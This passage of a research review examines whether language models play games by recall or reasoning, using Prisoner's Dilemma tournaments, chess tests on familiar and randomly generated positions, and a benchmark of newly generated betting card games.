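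The threshold depends on the opponent. Against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, a player can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. This raises the threshold from 0.5 to 2/3 with the textbook payoffs, but with *P* = 2.5 it stays at 0.8, so the prediction is the same. Against someone who always defects, cooperating always scores lower than defecting. The experimenter should therefore tell the model which strategy it faces, or at least use a fixed opponent to which the best reply is known. When the chance of ending is 25 per cent, the margin is only half a point (12.5 against 12), so the test needs many matches. The prompt also has to give the chance of ending as a number. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* tells its model only that there is a good chance of another round, which suits the paper's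 purpose but is too vague to compare with a threshold.

### The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the horizon but kept the textbook payoffs in all seven tournaments. In the standard set-up, 24 players (two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models) all played matches against one another. The prompt gave the models the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round and the moves so far. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored above average gained copies and weaker ones lost them. In one tournament they brought back a randomly moving player in every phase, and in another most of the players were language models. They ran each combination of models and ending probability only once.

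| Share of moves that were cooperative | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

By the threshold of 0.5, cooperation can be worthwhile when the chance of the game ending after each round is 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it is 75. Gemini 2.5 Flash's play fits this well, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most at 75 per cent, where cooperation made least sense. In the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending, the two copies of Gemini grew to sixteen, and GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. These counts exaggerate the difference in their play. Gemini averaged 2.207 points per move and GPT-4o mini 2.171, but the rule for copying players squares each strategy's score relative to the average, so small gaps grow quickly. Points per move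 are therefore a better measure of strategic competence than the number of survivors.

One of Payne and Alloui-Cros's three arguments against recall is that the matches were novel. That is stronger evidence against recall of a solution than against recall of a procedure. The opponents were also less novel than this argument suggests. At the start of the standard tournaments, 20 of the 24 players were classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which the literature describes in detail. Gemini sometimes identified them by name in its explanations. The payoffs were also the textbook ones, so a model could recognise the game and apply standard advice.

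Varying the chance of ending is better evidence, because it changed the solution and Gemini's play changed with it. But the fall in cooperation from 77 to 2 per cent also fits the rule "defect when the game is about to end". To rule that out, an experimenter would have to keep the ending probability at 25 per cent and raise *P* to 2.5. None of the seven tournaments does this.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue from the models' styles of play, which differed widely even though all the models were presumably trained on the same literature. In the tournament made up mostly of language models, Claude 3 Haiku went back to cooperating 63 per cent of the time after an opponent had exploited it, GPT-4o mini 47 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9 per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros call such profiles strategic fingerprints. But these differences may be habits rather than signs of reasoning. Each company trains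 its models differently, and the literature contains both forgiving and ruthless strategies, so two models could recall the same texts and still follow different advice. A fingerprint consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, so even tit-for-tat, a fixed rule that involves no reasoning, has one.

A model's pattern of cooperation is harder to explain as a habit if it changes when the game's solution changes. After a round of mutual cooperation, Gemini cooperated again 99 per cent of the time when the chance of the game ending was 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it was 25, and never when it was 75. GPT-4o mini cooperated again 99, almost 100 and 100 per cent of the time under the same conditions. The tournaments therefore provide some evidence that Gemini took the horizon into account and almost none that GPT-4o mini did, a difference that averaging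 across models would hide.

The remaining argument is based on the models' explanations. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models label a random tenth of them for whether they mentioned the horizon and whether they discussed the opponent. The two classifiers agreed on 84 per cent of the horizon labels and 87 per cent of the opponent labels. By the labels they agreed on, Gemini mentioned the horizon in about 95 per cent of its explanations and the OpenAI models in 76 per cent. When an opponent had just defected, the OpenAI models retaliated 76 per cent of the time if their explanation discussed that opponent, and never if it did not. These are correlations, and a model that had already settled on retaliation might produce the same explanation.

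A model can also mention a fact without using it. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini notes the 75 per cent chance that the match will end, then cooperates to build trust for later rounds, even though that decision doesn't follow from the number it cited.

A mistake by Gemini is more persuasive. In the same tournament, when the match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that it should last four rounds on average and decided to cooperate. The correct average is 1.33 rounds; four would be right for a 25 per cent chance. Cooperating was wrong for the actual game but suited the one Gemini had described, as we would expect if the written calculation had affected the choice. But in the same explanation Gemini also wrote that tit-for-tat has proven highly effective and praised it as nice, retaliatory and forgiving, which is the standard summary in books about the game. Either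 recall or the calculation could therefore have led Gemini to cooperate. To show which the move depended on, an experiment would have to correct the four to 1.33 and let Gemini continue from there.

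## Comparing familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Databases of past chess games show how common each position is, which helps an experimenter estimate how often it appeared in a model's training data. With an altered matrix game, the experimenter can only guess how often the original appeared. Because the rules of chess are the same in every position, the experimenter can compare a model's moves in common positions with its moves in positions that are almost certainly absent from the training data. Chess engines, which are far stronger than any human player, can score every move.

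Chess has roughly 10⁴³ legal positions, and most games soon move beyond the well-known ones. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) simulated 50 games in which both sides chose among an engine's three best moves. They counted a position as known if it appeared in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. They also counted every position with seven or fewer pieces, because published tables contain the solutions to all of them. The share of known positions was high in the opening, fell quickly to its lowest point around move 30, and rose again from about move 49. A test of recall should therefore take its familiar positions from the opening.

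### Position notation and centipawn loss

There are two common ways to give a language model a chess position as text. Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) describes a single position. The starting position is

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

Each group between slashes is one row of the board. Lower-case letters are Black's pieces, capitals are White's, and digits count empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move, the castling rights, any square where an en passant capture is possible, and two move counters. Portable Game Notation (PGN) lists the moves of a game. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that FEN carries no history, while a reader of PGN has to replay the moves to find where the pieces are.

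Centipawn loss measures how much a move worsens the player's position. A centipawn is one hundredth of the value of a pawn. The engine evaluates the position before and after the move, from the point of view of the player who makes it, and Pleiss and colleagues calculate

loss = min(max(0, *eval before* − *eval after*), 1,000)

If the evaluation falls from +60 to −90, the move has lost 150 centipawns. They treat a loss below 10 as equal to the engine's own choice, 10 to 50 as a minor inaccuracy, 50 to 100 as a noticeable mistake and anything well above 100 as a blunder. The engine can be wrong, so small losses in a single position mean little. For example, one of the best-known replies in the Ruy López opening loses 13 centipawns by this measure.

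### The 2023 result

Interest in language models that play chess grew in September 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave it the PGN record of a game in progress, with a heading that named two world champions as the players, and had it predict the next move. The model played about as well as a skilled human and made at least a few thousand moves, all of them legal, even though many of the positions had never appeared online.

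Carlini's tentative explanation was that most games on the internet are good, so predicting the next move usually means playing a good one. The model's reply to a joke opening fits this explanation. When White played the terrible second move of bringing out the king, the model did the same, as human players often do for fun.

Carlini then gave the model chess puzzles with two different histories, either the moves of the real game or a legal but absurd sequence that ended in the same position. With the absurd history, the model solved only about half as many puzzles. He could not tell whether the model had inferred that the players were weak and so predicted weak moves, or whether the strange sequence had disrupted its internal record of the board. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes later research in which weak or implausible moves in the history also led models to play worse.

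Most later models were poor at chess, at least at first. According to Willison (2024), the blogger Dynomight thought that the chat format made them play much worse. Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the 2023 model by giving it three examples and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own. Bad play in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned chess. Training data may also matter. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-4's pretraining data included PGN games, but only by players rated 1800 or higher.

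### Three classes of position

Pleiss and colleagues used 500 positions in each of three classes:

- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in the database of strong players' games. All are from the opening.
- Random-move positions came from 20 random legal half-moves (ten by each side) from the start. Pleiss and colleagues discarded any that were in the database.
- Random-placement positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The generator rejected boards that broke basic rules, such as a board where the side that had just moved was still in check.

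Familiar positions are treated as in-distribution, meaning similar to the training data, and random placements as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike it. Random-move positions fall in between, because the pieces and pawns still stand roughly where they would in a real opening. This ordering is an estimate, because the companies that make the models do not publish their training data.

Each model received a position in FEN and had to return the best move with a justification of at most three sentences. The move had to come first, so a model that followed this format committed to a move before writing its reasons. Pleiss and colleagues tested three generations of GPT in September and October 2025 and added Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026. The engine Stockfish scored the moves, and an illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns.

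They summarise the difference between familiar and unfamiliar positions as a ratio:

*R*gen = average loss on out-of-distribution positions / average loss on in-distribution positions

A ratio of 1 would mean that a model plays equally well in both sets of positions. One baseline picks a legal move at random. The other is Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing itself, given two seconds per position. Leela made no illegal moves and lost an average of 25 centipawns per move.

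The table gives the average loss in centipawns, with the percentage of illegal moves in brackets. The last column is calculated from the losses. All models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, if they had one.

| Model | Familiar | Random moves | Random placement | *R*gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) | 4.9 |
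| GPT-5 | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) | 52 |

Every model plays worse as the positions become less familiar. But *R*gen is a poor way to compare models. GPT-3.5 has the best ratio and Gemini the worst, although Gemini had the lowest loss in every class and GPT-3.5 the highest. No loss can exceed 1,000, and all five models come fairly close to that on random placements, so the ratio mostly reflects how well a model plays familiar positions. Pleiss and colleagues note that the ratio is meaningful only for models that beat random play on familiar positions. That rules out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but Gemini's ratio is still twice Claude's, even though Gemini's losses are lower. An experimenter should report the losses alongside the ratio.

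### Separating illegal moves from weak ones

The average loss combines two kinds of failure:

average loss = (share of legal moves × their average loss) + (share of illegal moves × 1,000)

For GPT-4o on random placements, this is 0.324 × 535 + 0.676 × 1,000 = 849, and illegal moves contribute four fifths of the total. Even on familiar positions, where only 3 per cent of GPT-5's moves were illegal, those few moves account for 30 of its 56 centipawns. The 1,000 points are a choice, justified by the rule that an illegal move loses the game. A smaller penalty would change most of the numbers in the table above. Pleiss and colleagues therefore also report the loss on legal moves alone:

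| Model | Familiar | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54 | 394 | 749 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 325 | 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 26 | 292 | 537 |

The decline remains, so the penalty alone doesn't explain it. But some other conclusions change. A random legal move in a familiar position loses roughly 100 centipawns. GPT-3.5 does far worse than that if illegal moves count, and about twice as well if they don't. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the total loss on familiar positions fell by 68 per cent, but the loss on legal moves fell by only 26 per cent, so most of the improvement came from following the rules more often. *R*gen also depends on the scoring. When GPT-5 is allowed more reasoning, its ratio rises from about 15 to 31 with illegal moves included, but stays at about 20 without them.

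Leaving out illegal moves can also distort the comparison with random play. On random placements, Pleiss and colleagues found that no GPT model without extended reasoning beat random play, even when only legal moves were counted. However, GPT-5's average covers only the 35 per cent of positions where it found a legal move, while the random player's average covers all 500. When a player is in check, there may be only two or three legal moves, and a random choice among them will often be the best one. Language models made illegal moves most often in these positions, which were then left out of their averages. A fairer comparison would run the random player on exactly the positions that remain for each model.

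The experimenter can also give the model a list of legal moves to choose from. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which models play whole games, reports that performance fell by almost 30 per cent for Grok 3 Mini and almost 10 per cent for o4-mini when they could no longer ask for the legal moves. A test with a list measures only the choice of move, so the experimenter needs a second test without the list to measure knowledge of the rules.

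### Are the random positions stranger or just harder?

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence that models fail to generalise. They argue that good moves may be harder to find in some positions than in others, but the rules are always the same and take a limited number of steps to check. A person who knows the rules might therefore need more time on an unfamiliar board but should not break them more often. In support, they cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for checks on boards with unfamiliar symbols and made errors less than 1 per cent of the time, though they did not test human players on their own positions.

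Their own breakdown weakens this argument because, although the rules are the same, the rule about check applies far more often in the random placements. The side to move is in check in 54 per cent of them, compared with 0.4 per cent of the familiar positions and 3.4 per cent of the random-move positions. A player in check must get out of it at once, so most otherwise legal moves are illegal. In one of their examples, White is in check and has a pawn one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 promotes the pawn and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, captures with a knight, but both moves ignore the check. Depending on the model, between 57 and 97 per cent of all illegal moves on random placements came in positions where the side to move was in check.

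Check does not fully explain the difference. Even among positions without check, every model made more illegal moves on random placements than on random-move positions. GPT-4o's rate was 33 per cent on random-move positions and 52 per cent on random placements. A repeat of the study could exclude boards with a check or include equal numbers of them in every class.

The random-move positions offer the cleaner comparison. They have nearly as much material as the familiar ones, slightly more legal moves (31 on average instead of 26) and few checks. Yet the share of illegal moves rose from 3 to 21 per cent for GPT-5, from 2 to 17 per cent for Claude and from 0.2 to 8 per cent for Gemini. Unfamiliarity is one plausible cause. Another is that twenty random half-moves scatter the pieces in ways that make a board harder to read.

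Random moves also make good moves harder to find. They leave pieces undefended, so a player who overlooks a capture may lose several hundred centipawns at once, whereas a quiet opening position often has several almost equal moves. Pleiss and colleagues try to correct for this by dividing each model's loss on legal moves by the random player's loss in the same class. The decline remains, but the correction accounts only for how much mistakes worsen a position, not for how far ahead a player must look to avoid them.

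Leela's average loss was 4 centipawns in its best class and 54 in its worst, a ratio of almost 14. These were probably the familiar positions and the random placements. If so, Leela's *R*gen is close to GPT-5's, although Leela never saw a human game and cannot have memorised human openings. But its games against itself also began from the normal starting position, so random placements were unfamiliar to Leela too, and its decline can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty either. Pleiss and colleagues suggest using rare but reachable positions with the same material and number of legal moves as common ones. They doubt that a perfect match is possible, because an unusual arrangement of pieces is much of what makes a position unfamiliar.

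### Notation and settings

Some of the decline could come from misreading the position. *ChessQA* (2025) argues that models have almost certainly seen FEN in training, since databases, engines and forums use it widely. But a model that knows the notation may still find some strings easier to read than others. The FEN of a common opening is likely to split into tokens that the model has often seen together, while a random placement may split into rare fragments. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test other input formats. They argue that a system that had learned the rules would also cope with unusual strings. That may be true, but a model that misreads the board has a different problem from one that reads it correctly and can't apply the rules. As with the payoffs of a matrix game, an experimenter can check the model's reading separately by asking it to list every piece and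 its square, then score its play only on the positions it read correctly.

Other studies suggest that the effect of notation varies. *ChessArena* (2025) found that PGN improved play when models had no list of legal moves, probably because PGN is closer to what they had seen in training. In *LLM CHESS*, Grok 3 Mini played about equally well with three ways of representing the board, while o4-mini did better with FEN than with the other two. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that the way moves are written had a large effect, and suggests that models do better with standard notation because they have seen more of it.

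Move lists only partly solve the problem, because many random placements could never arise in a real game and so have no move list. The random-move positions do have one, but it is twenty absurd half-moves long, and Carlini's experiment suggests that such a history would itself make a model play worse. FEN at least keeps that history out of the prompt.

The reasoning settings also limit the comparison between companies. Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Gemini with minimal reasoning and Claude with extended thinking switched off to make the models more comparable. However, we can infer little from the results about what Claude or Gemini could do if allowed to work through the position in writing. GPT-5's share of illegal moves on random placements fell from 65 to 12 per cent at a moderate reasoning setting.

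Claude's answers show that even the low setting was not the same for every model. Its interface required a limit on answer length, which Pleiss and colleagues set at 1,024 tokens. On 200 of the 500 random placements, Claude began to reason in free text, against instructions, and reached the limit. Answers cut off before giving a legal move counted as illegal. Excluding the cut-off answers, Claude's illegal-move rate on random placements falls from 72 to 54 per cent. The remaining positions may be easier, so Claude would not necessarily have scored 54 per cent without the limit.

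### A transformer trained only on chess

A much smaller network followed the rules far better on unfamiliar boards. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on about 525 million positions from online games. It learned to predict Stockfish's preferred move from a position in FEN. The network does not search ahead or write out any reasoning, and nothing forces its move to be legal.

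Mészáros and colleagues controlled the training data, so they could guarantee that certain boards were new to the network. They removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game (three queens, for example) or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They also tested the network on starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, and on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights.

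They distinguish two abilities. *Rule extrapolation* means continuing to make legal moves in situations unlike any in training. *Strategy adaptation* means finding good moves when the rules are the same but the usual strategies no longer suit the position. They measure strategy adaptation by how often the network's move matches Stockfish's first choice.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
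|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with unseen combinations of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network follows the rules much more reliably than it finds Stockfish's move. The second column exaggerates the difference, though, because several opening moves are often about equally good. The puzzles have only one good move, which makes agreement with Stockfish more likely. Centipawn loss would be a fairer measure. Mészáros and colleagues also report how often the network's move is among Stockfish's top ten, but this is too lenient. The network scores 88.8 per cent on Chess960 starts, which have at most 20 legal moves, so a random legal move would be in the top ten at least half the time.

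The network's opening moves show some habit. It advanced the d- or c-pawn two squares (d4 or c4) in 72 per cent of the Chess960 starts, although the pieces behind those pawns varied from start to start. Stockfish did so in 28 per cent. Both moves are common in ordinary chess.

Whole games show the same partial adaptation. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The network scored 61 per cent in standard chess and finished third of six, but only 36 per cent in Chess960, where it finished fifth. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture them all. The network came last in this variant, with 15 per cent. Still, 96 per cent of its moves were legal, and it won 76 of 500 games, including 45 as Black, whose objective it had never trained for. In public online games, its rating was about the same in standard chess (1550) and Chess960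 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because human opponents also lose the help of memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both. They could not choose the online opponents, so the tournaments are better evidence.

### How both results can hold

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that language models rely on familiar patterns, while Mészáros and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn rules that apply beyond its training data. Both can be right, because the systems learned chess differently. The small transformer that Mészáros and colleagues studied was trained on hundreds of millions of positions in one notation, each paired with a strong move. A general language model learns chess from whatever games and discussions are in its training text, which also covers many other subjects. The small transformer's results therefore show that a transformer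 can learn to follow the rules on unfamiliar boards without written reasoning, but not that a given language model has done so.

The boards were also unfamiliar in different ways. On the crowded knight boards, White is to move and Black has only a king, which cannot give check or pin a piece, so almost any knight or rook move is legal unless it lands on one of White's own pieces. Neither side is in check at the start of a Chess960 game. The rule against leaving one's own king in check, which caused most of the illegal moves in the other study, therefore hardly applies on these boards, however extreme they look. The small network made four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles, all involving a pinned piece, which is one that cannot move without exposing its own king. It handled 338 other puzzles with pinned pieces correctly, so this was a rare error.

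A direct comparison would test the small network on the 500 random placements and the language models on the unfamiliar puzzles, and score both by legality and centipawn loss. If the network also makes illegal moves when it starts in check, the positions are a large part of the explanation; otherwise, the training is.

Neither study shows how a system chooses its moves. A drop in performance on unfamiliar boards fits both recall and a patchy world model, as does failure at any other unseen game. Stored positions can't easily explain reliably legal moves on new boards, but a network could make such moves without a complete internal board by learning separate rules for each kind of piece. Researchers have looked for such a board directly using probes, small classifiers that read facts from a network's internal activity.

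### Models that outplay the players they imitate

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Transcendence* why a model that plays better than anyone in its training data isn't necessarily doing more than recall. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the next move in online games, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The 1000 and 1300 models reached a rating of about 1500, but the 1500 model did not exceed the players it had learned from.

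The difference comes from how the software picks a move from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls this. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each move as often as its probability suggests. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. A model that perfectly imitates *k* players assigns each move *y* in position *x* the average of their probabilities:

*f*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) × [*f*₁(*y* | *x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y* | *x*)]

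Suppose each of three players finds the best move 60 per cent of the time and otherwise makes a blunder unique to that player. A model that imitates their average gives the best move a probability of 60 per cent and each blunder about 13 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the model is right 60 per cent of the time, like the players, while near 0 it is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in this idealised setting, a model at temperature 1 can never beat the best player it learned from, and that a low temperature acts as a majority vote. But if all three players make the same blunder 60 per cent of the time, a model at low temperature will make it every time.

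The experiments fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-rated model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, mostly through large gains in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues also found less variety in the moves of the group rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who does. Voting therefore helps less as the players improve.

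This kind of improvement needs no search or reasoning about the position, and Zhang and colleagues say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. But the model must do more than look up the players' votes, because most positions after move 16 occur only once in the training data, with a single recorded move. To benefit from voting there, the network must treat similar positions alike. That goes beyond recalling exact positions, but the network could still be recalling close matches.

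Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish voting from two other ways a model can outperform its sources in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. A model can follow the source that knows most about a question, which works if people write more about what they know well. It can also combine knowledge from several sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. They tested voting with invented facts and simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made different errors, the model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

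Only the third way, combining knowledge, applies to questions unlike any the sources answered. In chess, an experimenter cannot infer this ability from a model's high rating in ordinary games, because a vote among the moves played in similar positions could produce the same rating. The experimenter would have to compare the model with its human sources on unfamiliar positions.

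## Testing on newly generated games

Even a new chess position follows the usual rules, and a model's training data may include a lot of advice about chess. An experimenter can instead generate a game with new rules. If the game was created after the model was trained, the model cannot have memorized its solution.

### What a new game rules out

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a generator of card games with betting. They point out that a model can't have memorised the solution to a new game, but it can still use general strategic knowledge from other games. In a new betting game, for example, it can follow a remembered procedure, such as the usual poker advice to bet more with strong hands and bluff occasionally.

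Testing a model on new deals of a known game rules out less than testing it on a new game. In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) fine-tuned a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 examples of strong play mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples. Its win rate in their trading card game rose from 16 to 30 per cent, although the examples did not include the exact games used in the test. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format, because the software replaced any move it could not read with a random one. Training another copy on random moves in the same format would show how much of the gain came from learning the format.

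Alrashed and colleagues keep their game new by publishing its engine but not the 30 cards used for testing. If the cards leak, the researchers can replace them. An experimenter with a game generator can produce another game instead.

### Generating and checking the games

Shadarevian and colleagues generate two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Their software uses a random number, called a seed, to choose the deck, the number of private cards, the betting order and extra phases such as auctions. The same seed and settings always produce the same game. The software combines the explanations of each rule into a rulebook.

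Many random combinations make poor games, so the next step is to reject those. The researchers simulated 2,000 deals of random play for each seed and discarded a game if

- players made more than ten moves each on average,
- one seat won more than 65 per cent of the deals that had a winner,
- more than 40 per cent of the conditions in its rules were almost always or almost never true,
- more than 20 per cent of its phases occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of deals, or
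- some branch of the rules could never apply.

Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. The researchers chose 50 of these for the benchmark, each time adding the game least like those already selected.

The experimenter also needs to know how complex each game is. Measuring this by how badly language models play would be circular, so Shadarevian and colleagues used simulations of simple players instead. They measured five properties:

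- *State space* is the number of different situations that players reach in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale.
- *Temporal contingency* is how much the comparison between moves depends on later play and unseen cards.
- *Opponent dependence* is how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
- *Information* is how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account when it plans.
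- *Precision* is how much a small departure from the best move costs.

Temporal contingency matters most for the results. At each decision, the researchers simulated every available move in 360 contexts, which combined different later play, opponents and unseen cards. The variance of the payoffs has three parts:

*V*total = *V*move + *V*context + *V*move×context

The first part is large if some moves are better on average, and the second if some contexts give better results whichever move the player makes. The third, *V*move×context, is large if the better move changes with the context. Temporal contingency is the average of *V*move×context / *V*total over all decisions. But it doesn't isolate planning. Shadarevian and colleagues note that a one-move game in which the player guesses a hidden coin gets the highest possible value, 1, although there is nothing to plan.

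New rulebooks also need checking, since nobody has played the games before. Of the 50 rulebooks, 34 left out or misstated a detail, and the engine had one bug that affected about 1 per cent of matches. Reruns with corrected text and software moved no model by more than one rank. One useful check was to have another language model rebuild each game from its rulebook alone and compare the result with the original. This check caught 66 of the 68 harmful rule changes that the researchers planted.

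Finally, each pair of models plays the same deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so a strong hand or a favourable seat helps both equally.

### One generated game

Seed 4643 shows what can be new in such a game. Each player starts with 10 chips, pays 3 into the pot and receives three cards from a deck of eight: the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Certain hands let a player secretly look at one of the opponent's cards. Players may bet any amount in the first round and one chip at a time in the second. Between the rounds, each may take another look, with a 50 per cent chance of having to pay a chip, and then both draw a card. Depending on the cards, a round of simultaneous moves (Press, Hold or Bluff) and an offer to swap cards may follow. The player with the higher total of card ranks wins, with 3 added for a pair of jacks and 3 subtracted for each king.

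Poker habits mislead a player here in at least two ways. A king is worth 13 − 3 = 10 points, no more than a 10, while a queen is worth 12. The look between the rounds is also useless. The players already hold six of the eight cards, so the draw empties the deck, and a player who then holds four cards knows that the opponent has the other four. The look may cost a chip, and it only reveals what the player is about to learn from the draw. A model that relies on the general advice to look at an opponent's cards when possible would take the look, while a model that counts the cards would decline it.

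### The tournament

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and Shadarevian and colleagues added three newer ones in September. The full tournament has 40,412 matches. Each match is a single deal, and the models have no memory of earlier deals. The prompt lists the legal actions.

The researchers give each model a strength *α*, so that model *i*'s expected chip margin over model *j* is *αᵢ* − *αⱼ* and the strengths sum to zero. The margin is one player's gain plus the other's loss, so winning 3 chips is a margin of 6. The table shows the strengths with 95 per cent intervals. Asterisks mark the models added in September.

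| Model | All 50 games | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 (0.24 to 0.64) | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | +0.11 |
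| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 (−0.56 to −0.39) | −1.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.47) | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) | −4.05 |

The top four models' intervals overlap, so GPT-6 Astra may not be the best. The September models have the widest intervals because each played only three to five opponents.

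The gap between the best and worst model grows from 3.3 chips per game overall to 5.6 on the eight hardest games. Without Llama, the gap in the table still grows, from about 1.3 to 2.7. But the result is partly circular, because the researchers ranked the games by a weighted mix of the five properties and took the weights from the models' own results. Choosing the eight games by temporal contingency alone avoids this and still gives a gap of 5.2, while an unweighted average of all five properties gives only about 3.9. Harder games may also have higher stakes, and adjusting for that reduces the gap on the eight hardest games from 1.7 to 1.35 times the overall gap.

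The stronger models therefore gain most in games where the best move depends on how the deal unfolds. General betting advice should be least useful in those games, so this result supports a world model or reasoning more than recall. A larger reasoning budget raised the average margin in all four model families tested, but the increase was clear in only one.

Some of the gap may come from reading skill, since the rulebooks run from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters. Controlling for rulebook length barely changed the effect of temporal contingency, but it removed more than half of Llama's extra losses in games with a large state space, so the length of the rulebooks may have caused much of Llama's trouble there.

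### Play against the equilibrium

A tournament only ranks models against each other. To measure their absolute skill, the researchers solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95 per cent interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

Breaking even against equilibrium play is easier than it sounds. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads will break even, despite being highly exploitable.

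Shadarevian and colleagues therefore also looked at individual decisions. They define a move's regret as the number of chips it gives up compared with the best move, if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a move with zero regret 99.1 per cent of the time. Where the equilibrium calls for a mixed strategy, the researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9 per cent of these situations, so it did not randomise as the equilibrium requires. But if all its other moves followed the equilibrium, a perfect opponent could exploit this to win only about 0.02 chips per deal.

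Crude rules of thumb are unlikely to produce so few errors in new games, so the result favours a world model or reasoning, or at least a remembered procedure that the models applied correctly to new rules. The result covers only games small enough to solve. The researchers could score individual decisions in only two of the 16 or so hardest games included in the frontier models' average, and most of those models made more errors in those two.

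Good play against the equilibrium also doesn't guarantee a win against a weak player. In one three-card game, GPT-6 Astra bluffed with a jack, as the equilibrium sometimes requires. Llama called every time, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each bluff. GPT-6 Astra had only one deal and no memory, so it couldn't learn that Llama never folds.

In another experiment, models could read their opponent's strategy in advance. Three language models wrote complete playing programs for 20 of the games, and the researchers added the opponent's program to the rulebook. On five solved games, they scored each player from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the program (slightly above 1 because of sampling error) and 0.81 without it, while Llama scored 0.53 with or without it. No training document could contain the best reply to a new program in a new game, so GPT-5.4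 must have worked it out from the text, in writing or internally.

### Results in other games

If each model had a separate set of remembered tricks for betting games, its rank should change in games without betting. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this with six new games built on the same software: three card games, a board game in which players see only part of the board, a market and a contract negotiation. The ranking of ten models in each game matched their benchmark ranking fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.66 to 0.88. Combining the six games raised the correlation to 0.95.

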